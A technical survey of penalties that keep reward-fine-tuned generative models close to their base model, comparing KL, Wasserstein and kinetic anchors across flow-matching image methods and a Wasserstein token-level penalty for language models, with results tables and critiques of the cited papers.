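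The kinetic penalty also depends on the mixture of noise and data used to train the base model, not just on the model's outputs. The factor π/2 comes from the straight-line mixture. A flow trained on the mixture cos(πt/2)·noise + sin(πt/2)·data produces exactly the same outputs, but the same calculation gives a shift of sg/λ. Two base models that generate identical images can therefore need different values of λ for the same result.

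The penalties also differ in how much variety they leave around a peak in the reward. For the reward −(x − a)², with s = λ = 1, the mean moves two thirds of the way to a under the KL penalty, and the variance falls to 0.33. Under the Wasserstein penalty, every sample moves two thirds of the way, so the mean moves equally far but the variance falls to 0.11. Under the kinetic penalty, every sample moves 76 per cent of the way and the variance falls to 0.06.

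Approximating the correction makes this contraction stronger. Huang, Lin and colleagues analyse a sampler that always computes its correction from the base model's trajectory, ignoring later corrections. In this example, the approximation moves the mean 96 per cent of the way and reduces the variance to 0.002. Their remedy is to stop correcting partway through sampling and let the base flow finish the image.

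### VGG-Flow

VGG-Flow, the method of Liu, Xiao and colleagues, trains a second network to estimate the gradient of the value function. One loss term makes this network satisfy the HJB equation along sampled trajectories, and another makes it match the reward gradient at the final image. The algorithm then trains the image generator so that its correction equals the estimate divided by λ.

The network learns a correction to an initial guess of the gradient, because learning the whole gradient from scratch would be slow. To form the guess, the method takes one large step from a partly generated image x to the predicted final image x + (1 − t)v(x, t) and computes the reward gradient there. It then multiplies that gradient by t², because the prediction is poor early on.

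Liu, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on three learned rewards, with 400 updates for every method. The table gives their results for the aesthetic score. Diversity measures how much images vary in the features of DreamSim, a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. Drift is a distance between the fine-tuned and base models' images for the same prompt. The base model's own drift isn't zero because two batches of its images differ by chance.

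| | Aesthetic score | Diversity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 |
| ReFL (no penalty) | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 |
| DRaFT (no penalty) | 9.54 | 7.8 | 1,518 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 465 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 |
| VGG-Flow, adjoint variant | 7.52 | 11.2 | 1,170 |

ReFL and DRaFT follow the reward gradient through part of the sampling process, without a penalty. VGG-Flow reached a lower score than either but kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. It scored higher than Adjoint Matching and drifted less. On HPS and PickScore, it matched ReFL's reward with more diversity (18.4 against 14.1 on HPS), but on PickScore it drifted slightly further from the base model than ReFL or DRaFT.

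These results don't show that the kinetic penalty is the better anchor. The last row of the table uses the same penalty as VGG-Flow but computes the value gradient by working backwards along each trajectory instead of learning it with a network. This variant kept half as much diversity as VGG-Flow and drifted three times as far. It also used a lower learning rate, 0.0001 instead of 0.0005. The estimator and training settings therefore changed the outcome at least as much as the choice between VGG-Flow and Adjoint Matching did.

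Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tuned λ separately for each method. For the aesthetic score, they used 1/50,000 for VGG-Flow and 1/5,000 for Adjoint Matching. For HPS, they used 1/30,000,000 for VGG-Flow and 1/300,000 for Adjoint Matching. When they varied λ for VGG-Flow, the reward rose at a rate proportional to 1/λ. Over a few hundred updates, λ mostly determined how fast the model moved, although in theory it determines where training converges. The measurements therefore describe models that had not yet converged, and would change with the number of updates.

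Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, reach a similar view by rewriting many fine-tuning methods in a common form. Each method trains the model toward the base model plus an estimate of the value gradient, and the methods differ mainly in how they compute the estimate and how strongly they apply it at each time. In this form, VGG-Flow reduces to its initial guess, the reward gradient at a one-step prediction, and Lee and colleagues treat its other components as redundant. They find that such estimates are severely biased when the image is still mostly noise, which is when the factor t² suppresses corrections. Since the early steps determine an image's composition, this factor may preserve much of the base model's variety regardless of the penalty.

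### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

Mammadov and colleagues also computed the kinetic optimum for their one-dimensional example, which has a standard normal base and a bell-shaped bump as the reward. At λ = 1/7, the average rewards are:

| Distance of the bump from the base mean | Base model | KL optimum | Kinetic optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.878 | 0.946 |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
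| 4 | 0.244 | 0.569 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.297 | 0.553 |

The kinetic optimum has the higher reward at every distance, and the gap grows as the bump moves away. Mammadov and colleagues conclude that transport helps most when the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs. But equal values of λ don't make the two penalties equally strong. At a distance of 5, lowering λ for the KL penalty from 0.14 to about 0.09 raises the KL optimum's average reward to 0.553, the same as the kinetic optimum's. The table shows that the KL penalty rises faster as the target moves into the tail, but not which optimum preserves more of the base model at a given reward.

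Mammadov and colleagues start from a flow map, a network that jumps from any time on a trajectory to any later time in one evaluation. Flow maps can generate an image in one to four steps, while an ordinary flow needs dozens. During fine-tuning, the algorithm jumps from noise to a state at time t, then to a random later time, and then to the final image. It uses the squared correction at the intermediate time to estimate the remaining penalty, and subtracts this from the final reward to get an unbiased estimate of the value of the state at time t. The gradient of that estimate is the training target for the correction, so the method doesn't need a second network. They prove that if the correction matches this gradient exactly in every round, each round improves the objective until it reaches the optimum.

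Training the flow map directly to maximise reward minus penalty failed, because the reward depended on the long jump from noise to image, while the penalty depended only on the velocity at single moments. The network learned to raise the reward by changing the jump and avoided the penalty by leaving the velocity almost unchanged. The method therefore trains the velocity on the value gradient and adds a loss that keeps the jumps consistent with the velocity.

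On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they fine-tuned a generator on HPS. With 250 sampling steps, WTF raised HPS from 0.218 to 0.330, while Adjoint Matching reached 0.243 with almost the same diversity. With a single step, WTF scored 0.319 and VFM, another one-step method, scored 0.307 with equal diversity. VFM did better on PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training.

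The text-to-image experiment used a model called TiM. Diversity is again measured with DreamSim, on a different scale from the VGG-Flow table.

| | Sampling steps | HPS | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 0.210 |
| WTF | 50 | 0.398 | 0.217 |
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 0.426 |
| WTF | 4 | 0.401 | 0.250 |

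At 50 steps, WTF's gain in HPS over the base model was about 50 per cent larger than Adjoint Matching's. Its gains in PickScore and ImageReward were only about 10 per cent larger, which suggests that much of the extra HPS reflects features that only HPS rewards.

The difference in training compute is much larger. Every method had a budget of about 48 GPU-hours, and WTF reached Adjoint Matching's highest reward with 47 times less compute and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. The penalty probably doesn't account for most of this saving, because flow maps replace long sampling runs with a few jumps, and Flow-GRPO learns only from reward scores, without their gradients. The figures also exclude the compute needed to turn an ordinary flow into a flow map, for developers who don't already have one.

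The training settings also differed. WTF's learning rate was 50 times that of Adjoint Matching, its batches were nearly three times as large, and it trained more weights. Its λ varied during training because the algorithm keeps rescaling the reward gradient to match the typical size of the base velocity. Quadrupling WTF's reward scale raised HPS by 0.023 and lowered diversity by 0.022, a drop three times as large as WTF's diversity lead over Adjoint Matching.

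### The simplified reward gradient

The large WTF experiments also depart from the kinetic objective. The exact correction takes the reward gradient at the final image and carries it back through the Jacobian. For the image models, Mammadov and colleagues skip the Jacobian and apply the reward gradient directly to the half-formed image.

The Jacobian protects against unrealistic changes. Huang, Lin and colleagues prove that if all the base model's images lie on a smooth surface within the space of pixel values, the Jacobian removes every part of the reward gradient that points off the surface. Changing the half-formed image can only move the final image along the surface, so the off-surface part of the gradient contributes nothing when it is carried back to the half-formed image. The simplified gradient keeps the off-surface part.

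In the Gaussian example, skipping the Jacobian makes the correction equal to g/λ at all times. At g = λ = 1, the shifts are 0.31, 1.25 and 3.1 for standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10, compared with 0.16, 1.57 and 15.7 under the exact kinetic penalty. The narrow feature moves twice as far and the wide one only a fifth as far. All three shifts are closer to the Wasserstein optimum, where each feature moves by 1.

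The simplified version nevertheless worked better on images. After 800 updates, it had an HPS of 0.395 and a diversity of 0.195, compared with 0.377 and 0.163 for the version that follows the kinetic penalty exactly. Adjoint Matching had a higher diversity than both (0.210) but a lower HPS (0.357). WTF's small lead in diversity at 50 steps therefore depends on how long training ran.

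## Squared velocity differences in practical training losses

Most methods for fine-tuning flow models add the same term to the training loss:

E ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖²

These losses average the squared velocity difference over times t and partly generated images xₜ. Passaro and colleagues describe this term as the usual stand-in for the reverse KL divergence, while Fan and colleagues use it to bound the Wasserstein distance. Either description can be right, depending on where the points xₜ come from, how much weight each time gets, and how much noise the sampler adds.

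### One term, several penalties

Suppose the points lie on the fine-tuned model's own sampling trajectories. If the sampler adds noise, Girsanov's formula turns the squared difference into the path KL. With the straight-line mixture of noise and data, a squared velocity difference at time t then has the weight

(1 + σ²t/(2(1 − t)))² / (2σ²)

The weight is smallest under the memoryless schedule, where it equals t/(1 − t). It is infinite in a sampler without noise, where the unweighted term is the kinetic penalty.

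Many faster methods mix a finished output with fresh noise to get xₜ and compare the two velocities there, rather than at points on a trajectory. These noised points have the same distribution as points on the trajectories only if the network's velocity field is the one that ordinary flow training would learn from the model's own outputs. Khalafi and colleagues' formula for the endpoint KL depends on the same condition.

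If both networks meet this condition, the weight t/(1 − t) makes the term equal to the KL divergence between the final outputs. Other weights give different penalties. The table shows the size of the term when a normally distributed feature with standard deviation s shifts by 1.

| s | Weight t/(1 − t) | Equal weight | Weight 2(1 − t) | ½W2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
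| 10 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Fan and colleagues weight all times equally. RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching), the method that Passaro and colleagues build on, uses the weight 2(1 − t), which emphasises the noisy early states. This weighting brings the penalties on narrow and wide features closer together, as a transport cost would.

### The Lipschitz bound on W2

The Wasserstein label rests on an inequality. Run both models without sampling noise from the same starting noise, and let f(t) be the distance between their two samples at time t. The samples drift apart for two reasons: the velocity fields differ, and the samples are at different places. If the base velocity changes by at most L per unit of distance (it is Lipschitz with constant L), then

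df/dt ≤ ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖ + L f

where xₜ is the fine-tuned model's sample. Since f starts at zero, solving this gives

f(1) ≤ ∫ e^(L(1−t)) ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖ dt

Squaring both sides and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds f(1)² by (e^(2L) − 1)/(2L) times the integral of the squared difference. Sharing the starting noise pairs the outputs of the two models, so it defines a coupling, and W2² can't exceed the average of f(1)² under any coupling. Fan and colleagues state the result with the slightly larger constant e^(2L):

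W2² ≤ e^(2L) E ∫ ‖v_new(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖² dt

The average here is over the fine-tuned model's own trajectories, although their training loss uses artificially noised samples.

The constant is moderate for simple distributions and very large for others. In the earlier example with peaks at −2 and 2, samples near the boundary between the peaks separate quickly, and L is about 8.3. The constant e^(2L) is then about 16 million, so the bound on W2 is very loose even when the velocity term is small.

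The bound can also be loose because the velocity can change without affecting the outputs. For example, if a base model's outputs follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, we can add a velocity that rotates every sample around the origin at a rate ω. The distribution is rotationally symmetric at every time, so the rotation leaves it unchanged, and the KL divergence and W2 are both zero. But the added velocity has length ω times the distance from the origin, and the squared distance averages 4/3 over the path. For a quarter turn, with ω = π/2, the velocity term is 3.3. L is 1 here, so the bound gives only W2² ≤ 24.

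An exact optimum would not include such a rotation, because it would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. But a trained network may contain changes like this, and the velocity term then overstates how much the network's outputs have changed. Passaro and colleagues likewise object that the term penalises a change in the sampling process even when the distribution of finished images stays the same.

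### Reward-weighted training with a velocity term

Fan and colleagues call their method ORW-CFM-W2, for online reward-weighted conditional flow matching with W2 regularisation. It adds an anchor to their reweighting loop. Each round mixes the current model's outputs x₁ with fresh noise x₀ and trains the network to minimise

E[ exp(τr(x₁)) ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + α ‖v(xₜ, t) − v_base(xₜ, t)‖² ]

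The first part of the loss trains the flow with reward weighting, where τ sets how strongly the reward counts. The second part is the anchor, with strength α. The method needs only reward scores, not their gradients.

Their theorem says that after N rounds the model's distribution is proportional to

p(x) exp( Nτr(x) − β(D₀(x) + … + D_{N−1}(x)) )

Here Dₙ(x) is the average squared velocity difference over noised copies of x after n rounds, and β is proportional to α. According to this formula, an output loses probability if the velocities leading to it have moved far from the base model's. When α = 0, the formula gives the collapse onto the top-scoring output that Fan and colleagues proved for training without an anchor.

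The exponential penalty appears to rest on a general claim in the paper's appendix that training on any per-sample loss multiplies each sample's probability by exp(−γ·loss) for some constant γ. The appendix supports this claim by analogy with reinforcement learning, energy-based models and Bayes' rule. Least-squares training doesn't work this way in general, and the formula fails in the first round. Training starts at the base model, so D₀ is zero and the formula gives the full reweighting p(x) exp(τr(x)) for any α. But under the actual loss, a very large α would keep the network at the base velocity.

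The minimiser of the loss is easy to find directly. At each point it is an average of two velocities: the one that reward weighting alone would learn, weighted by the average of exp(τr) at that point, and the base velocity, weighted by α. If τr is small, both in itself and compared with α, each round adds τr to the exponent and then divides the total by 1 + α. After N rounds the distribution is approximately proportional to

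p(x) exp( (τ/α)(1 − (1 + α)^(−N)) r(x) )

This approaches the tilted distribution for λ = α/τ, which is the KL optimum. Training holds the noised samples fixed while it adjusts the velocities, so the loss never minimises the total cost of moving samples and doesn't lead to a Wasserstein optimum. The time weighting also cancels if it multiplies both parts of the loss and the network can fit each time separately. For strong rewards, the result may not be a tilt of this form.

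The loss also depends on the absolute level of the reward, unlike a KL-penalised objective. At τ = 0.1, adding 10 to every reward multiplies all the weights by 2.7, which has the same effect as dividing α by 2.7.

Fan and colleagues first trained a model of handwritten digits to produce only even ones. Without the anchor, its images became nearly identical. Values of α up to 0.8 kept more variety and lowered the reward only slightly. In a test on small photographs that rewarded compressibility, a larger α lowered both the reward and the distance from the base model. They estimated that distance with the velocity bound, so the test shows that α controls the velocities, but it doesn't show how closely W2 follows them.

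They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The comparison includes RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that train on the model's own samples. They measured diversity as the average distance between the images' CLIP features.

| | CLIP score without anchor | With anchor | Diversity without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
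| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The base model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. The anchor raised diversity with every method, and it also raised the reward. No anchor can raise the highest average reward a model could reach, so the gain must come from improving the training process. Each score is an average over only 64 images, and Fan and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

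### Weights that depend on the sample

A single α gives the velocity term the same weight for good and bad outputs. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues replace it with β₀ − A. The advantage A is an output's reward minus the average reward for its prompt, limited to the range from −1 to 1. With β₀ = 1, the weight runs from 0 for the best outputs to 2 for the worst. Their method, ADRPO, also multiplies the flow-training part by A instead of exp(τr), so the model learns to avoid below-average outputs, whereas exp(τr) only gives them less weight.

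These two changes fit together. If u is the velocity that flow training would aim for at a noised sample, the loss there is

A‖v − u‖² + (β₀ − A)‖v − v_base‖²

The squared terms in v add up to β₀‖v‖² for any value of A, so the loss always has a minimum, at v_base + (A/β₀)(u − v_base). With a fixed weight of 1 and A = −1, the squared terms would cancel, and the loss for that sample could fall without limit. The adaptive weight therefore keeps training stable as well as giving good outputs more freedom. Passaro and colleagues describe another method, AdvantageFlow, whose similar choice of weights keeps the loss for every sample convex.

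On Stable Diffusion 3, with the CLIP score as the reward, the results were:

| | CLIP score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.27 | 5.08 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 1.48 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 1.61 |

ADRPO kept the base model's diversity, within a standard error of about 0.5, and reached a higher CLIP score than FLUX.1, a model with six times as many parameters. But ADRPO differs from ORW-CFM-W2 in both parts of the loss, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight.

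A test on audio questions comes closer, because ADRPO changed only the weight on the KL penalty in GRPO, from a fixed 0.04 to 0.04 − A. With A limited to between −0.04 and 0.04, accuracy rose from 74.2 to 76.0 per cent. When that range was doubled, accuracy was still 75.7 per cent, even though the weight became negative for the best answers and the loss therefore rewarded departing from the base model on them.

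Like MARA, ADRPO relaxes the anchor most for high-scoring outputs, which exposes it to errors in the reward. The image results show no sign of harm from this, since ImageReward also rose, although it was not the training reward.

*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) varies the reward weight along the sampling path instead, because a final score doesn't show which stage of sampling made an image good or bad. Its method, AC-Flow, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a half-formed image. The weight on the flow-training loss becomes exp(τ(r − V)), where r is the final reward and V is the critic's prediction at that point. A good image therefore counts for more at stages where the critic predicted a lower reward.

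Training a critic alongside the generator is unstable, so AC-Flow rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, limits r − V to between −5 and 5, and ignores the critic for the first 500 steps. The anchor is the same velocity term with a fixed weight.

With the anchor, AC-Flow reached a CLIP score of 32.93 and a diversity of 2.77. Without it, AC-Flow scored 30.43 and 2.49. The base model scored 29.37 and 4.77. The anchored model's diversity was thus 42 per cent lower than the base model's, though the paper calls it slightly lower. The anchor recovered only about an eighth of the diversity lost without it. DPO kept a diversity of 4.37 with a CLIP score of 30.24. As in the earlier experiments, the anchor helped the reward at least as much as it helped diversity.

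All three of these papers use reward-weighted training with the velocity term, and their models have a diversity of 4.21, 3.86 and 2.54. The prompts and settings differ, so knowing that a model was trained with the term is little help in predicting how much variety it will keep.

### Penalties on the outputs themselves

A more direct approach is to compare the finished outputs of the two models. The objective becomes

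E_q[r(x)] − μR(q) − λ KL(q‖p)

where R(q) measures some difference between the distributions q and p, and μ is its weight. A reward scores one output at a time, but R depends on the whole distribution, so training needs a way to divide it among individual outputs.

Suppose a small amount ε of probability moves from output y to output x. This changes R by about ε(g(x) − g(y)), where the function g is the first variation of R. Moving probability toward outputs with a low g therefore reduces the penalty, and −μg(x) acts as an extra reward for x. By the same reasoning as for the ordinary KL penalty, the optimum satisfies

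q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( (r(x) − μg(x))/λ )

This has the form of a tilted distribution, with q on both sides of the equation because g depends on q. An algorithm has to estimate g from the current model's outputs, train on the adjusted reward, and repeat.

*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) optimises objectives of this general kind by following the gradient of the adjusted reward. Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), a method from Passaro and colleagues, uses only the adjusted reward's value, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as an object detector's count. DFR generates a group of images for each prompt, computes the extra reward for each image, and adds it to that image's advantage.

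One choice for R is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the form that DFR uses,

MMD² = E‖x − y‖ᵇ − ½E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − ½E‖y − y′‖ᵇ

where x and x′ are independent outputs of the fine-tuned model, y and y′ are independent outputs of the base model, and b is between 0 and 2. The first average is linear in q. The second is quadratic, so its derivative has a factor of 2 that cancels the ½. The third doesn't depend on q. The extra reward for an image x, before multiplying by μ, is therefore

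E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − E‖x − y‖ᵇ

The extra reward is high for images that are far from the model's other images and close to the base model's. In the earlier example with A and B one unit apart, suppose fine-tuning has raised A's share from 50% to 90%. The squared MMD is then 0.16, and the extra reward is −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B, which pushes the split back toward 50/50. Unlike a KL divergence, the MMD also grows with the distance between A and B.

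DFR measures distances in the compressed representation that the image generator already uses, so it needs no extra network. It sets b to 1.75. At b = 2, the squared MMD would compare only the means of the two distributions, so a model could collapse onto the average image without penalty.

Another choice is the Fréchet distance. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance compares their means m and covariance matrices Σ:

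‖m_q − m_p‖² + tr(Σ_q + Σ_p − 2(Σ_p^½ Σ_q Σ_p^½)^½)

This is the squared W2 between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. For a single feature f with standard deviations s_q and s_p, it reduces to (m_q − m_p)² + (s_q − s_p)². Differentiating with respect to the mean and the variance gives the extra reward

−2(m_q − m_p)f − (1 − s_p/s_q)(f − m_q)²

The first part pulls the mean back. If fine-tuning has halved the spread, the bracket 1 − s_p/s_q is −1, and the second part rewards images far from the mean. Changes that leave the means and covariances of the features intact don't affect the Fréchet distance.

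Passaro and colleagues also test a reward based on DreamSim features. It favours images that look unlike the rest of their group but doesn't pull them toward the base model.

All three versions keep the velocity term to stabilize training and limit drift. In principle the two penalties don't conflict, because R depends only on the finished images and gives no reason to change the trajectories that lead to each one.

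Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, the object-detection reward, and on drawing legible text. They ran every setting with three random seeds and evaluated the first saved model from each run that reached a target reward. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the base model's images for the same prompt, and diversity is the DreamSim distance between images. The first row of the table shows RAM with only the velocity term, at the weight that reached the target with the least drift.

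| | GenEval 0.96: drift | Diversity | Text 0.96: drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity term only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim reward | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The headline gains come from different versions and tasks. The DreamSim reward increased diversity by 29 per cent on GenEval, and the Fréchet reward reduced drift by 12 per cent on text, as measured with the features of a different network, DINOv2. The DreamSim version trains on one branch of the DreamSim network and is scored for diversity with another, so its lead on that measure is partly expected. The MMD version has no such link to any of the measures, and it still did better than the velocity term in all four columns, though only slightly in text diversity.

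Every version still lost variety. The base model's diversity was 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts.

Raising the weight of the velocity term did not produce the same results. On GenEval, training with a weight of 2 reached a reward of 0.96, while weights of 3 and 4 reached only 0.95 and 0.94. A weight of 1 also reached only 0.95, with more drift than a weight of 2, so here too a stronger anchor helped training up to a point.

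The extra rewards made each training step 3 to 9 per cent longer. Passaro and colleagues point out that these rewards also preserve the base model's biases along with its variety. The developer also has to tune two weights together. Every version in the comparison kept the velocity term, so the results show that output penalties are a useful addition to it, but not that they could replace it.

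## Wasserstein penalties for language models

The argument for a transport penalty on text is that KL divergence ignores how similar two words are in meaning. The difficulty of estimating KL, which is an argument for the penalty on images, is less of a problem for text.

### KL token by token

Write h for a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is

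KL(q‖p) = E_q [ sum over positions of KL(q(·|h)‖p(·|h)) ]

where the average is over texts from the fine-tuned model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes this identity as a lemma. The sum is exact if the end of the text counts as a token. In training, the penalty usually takes the form of a deduction of λ log(q(y|h)/p(y|h)) from the reward for each sampled token y.

KL estimates from sampled tokens are noisy and can even be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sample only the prefixes and compute the next-token KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Their estimate is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the sampled-token estimate. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, models trained with this estimator more often achieved the best trade-offs between reward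 and KL.

Estimating the gradient of the KL penalty takes more care than estimating its value. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that the gradient of the full KL penalises a token for all the divergence that follows it, while a token-level version counts only the divergence at the current position. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that one incorrect estimate of the gradient enforces no KL penalty.

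### Three tokens

Suppose a base model describes a picture of a small cat and gives the next token probabilities of 0.8 for "cat", 0.1 for "kitten" and 0.1 for "table". One fine-tuned model swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". If "cat" is 1 unit from "kitten" and both are 4 units from "table", the penalties are:

| | cat | kitten | table | KL | Transport cost |
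|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with "kitten" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.7 |
| Swap with "table" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 | 2.8 |

Both swaps have a KL of 0.7·log 8, in either direction. Any other divergence built from probability ratios would also give them equal values.

However, if the reward depends only on meaning, the KL optimum keeps the base model's mix of wordings for each meaning, as it does for any outputs with equal rewards. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL into a part between meanings and a part between wordings of the same meaning. If "cat" and "kitten" count as one meaning, the part between meanings is 0 for the first swap and 1.36 for the second. A developer could penalise only the part between meanings, but would need a way to sort outputs by meaning. The penalty would still treat all different meanings as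 equally far apart.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces each next-token KL divergence with a transport cost. The method, WPR, defines the distance c(i, j) between two tokens as the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The embeddings come from the base model and stay fixed. The distance is not squared, so the penalty is of the W1 type.

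The exact cost requires the best coupling P of the two next-token distributions, and with 100,000 tokens this table has ten billion entries. WPR instead minimises

sum of P(i, j) c(i, j) − ε H(P)

where H is the entropy of the coupling and ε is a small positive number. The entropy term spreads the coupling over more pairs, and the solution then has a simple form:

P(i, j) = u(i) K(i, j) v(j), where K(i, j) = exp(−c(i, j)/ε)

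The Sinkhorn iteration finds u and v by starting with all ones and alternating two steps:

1. Set u(i) to q(i) divided by the sum over j of K(i, j) v(j), so that the rows add up to the fine-tuned model's probabilities.
2. Set v(j) to p(j) divided by the sum over i of K(i, j) u(i), so that the columns add up to the base model's.

The penalty for token i is φ(i) = ε log u(i), the dual variable of the row constraint. It measures how fast the cost rises as the model shifts probability toward token i. Training subtracts λφ(i) from the reward for each sampled token i, so standard reinforcement learning code still works.

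At ε = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the penalty for "kitten" after the first swap is 1.02 higher than the penalty for "cat". After the second swap, the penalty for "table" is 4.02 higher. Under KL, the gap is 4.16 in both cases.

Na and colleagues print the formula for φ with a minus sign, which contradicts their definition of u and would turn the penalty into a bonus. Their measured penalties rise with KL, so this is probably a misprint. The theorem behind their method treats the rest of the cost formula as a constant. φ gives the correct gradient for a single prefix, but the omitted part varies between prefixes, and earlier tokens determine which prefix the model reaches. The training signal therefore doesn't fully account for a token's effect on later transport costs.

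WPR also shortens the computation in two ways. It keeps only the 512 nearest neighbours of each token and treats all others as infinitely far away. At each position, it keeps each model's 128 most likely tokens and the sampled token, and groups the rest into one dummy token. With these shortcuts, training time rose by only 2.5 per cent, though peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

### Win rates

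Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. They first fine-tuned it on example answers and used the result as the base model for every penalty. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of outputs on 50 random prompts, and repeated the comparison five times. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output.

| | Summaries: against base | Against reverse KL | Dialogue: against base | Against reverse KL |
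|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 85% | – | 83% | – |
| Forward KL | 32% | 4% | 81% | 56% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54% | 20% | 74% | 42% |
| α-divergence | 72% | 30% | 79% | 52% |
| Total variation | 36% | 5% | 75% | 38% |
| Chi-squared | 90% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| WPR | 92% | 61% | 85% | 62% |

WPR did best in every column, but its lead over reverse KL was smaller with other models. It won 53 per cent of comparisons on summaries with Gemma-7B and 56 per cent on dialogue with a Qwen model. It solved 8.8 per cent of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 8.3 per cent for KL. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, it scored 4.27, compared with 4.26 for the α-divergence and 4.00 for reverse KL.

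The five repeats use different prompts and answers but the same training run. Na and colleagues also chose the best λ for each method from eight values and did not compare the models at matched reward or matched drift. A higher win rate therefore doesn't establish that WPR preserves more of the base model.

Forward KL and total variation probably scored very low on summaries because training was unstable, which Na and colleagues attribute to exploding probability ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found, in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, that penalties based on different divergences gave similar trade-offs when the model stayed close to its base.

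### Do the token distances matter?

Na and colleagues offer some evidence that WPR responds to meaning. They compared each penalty with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. Lower WPR penalties were associated with higher similarity, with correlations of 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. The ten most likely next tokens were also slightly closer together after WPR training, at an average distance of 3.59 instead of 3.78.

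Those distances raise a numerical question. At ε = 0.01, a distance of 3.7 gives K = exp(−370), or about 10⁻¹⁶¹, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in training. Only tokens less than about one unit apart would have a nonzero K. If there were no such pairs, K would be 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, and n rounds of the iteration would give

φ(i) = ε(n − 1) log(q(i)/p(i)) + ε log q(i)

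This is a KL penalty with a small bonus for variety, and it doesn't depend on the embeddings. The number of rounds would only scale the penalty. With the ten rounds used for summaries, the chosen λ of 0.05 would act like a KL weight of 0.0045, close to the KL baseline's best weight of 0.005. The match is worse for dialogue, where the equivalent weight would be 0.00025 and the baseline's best was 0.001.

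Other results support this. The WPR and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92 during training. Cutting the iteration from ten rounds to five lowered the win rate against KL from 61 to 33 per cent, and thirty rounds gave 54 per cent. However, Na and colleagues report that the iteration converged in practice, which it wouldn't if every distinct pair had a K of zero. Near-synonyms may also be much closer than the average pair. Training with randomly shuffled embeddings would show how much the distances contribute, but their ablations don't include this.

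### The optimum for one token and for a whole text

For a single choice with known rewards, the exact transport optimum moves all the probability of token j to the token i with the highest r(i) − λc(i, j), as in the proximal map. Song, He and colleagues (2023) derive this formula in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* for reinforcement learning, where they limit the change between successive versions of a policy.

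Suppose "kitten" and "table" both have a reward of 1 and "cat" has a reward of 0. With a Wasserstein penalty at λ = 0.5, all of the probability on "cat" moves to "kitten", because the gain in reward exceeds the penalty for moving to "kitten" but not the penalty for moving to "table". The probabilities of "cat", "kitten" and "table" are then 0, 90 and 10 per cent. The KL optimum at the same λ is 35, 32 and 32 per cent, and no other λ would make it favour "kitten" over "table".

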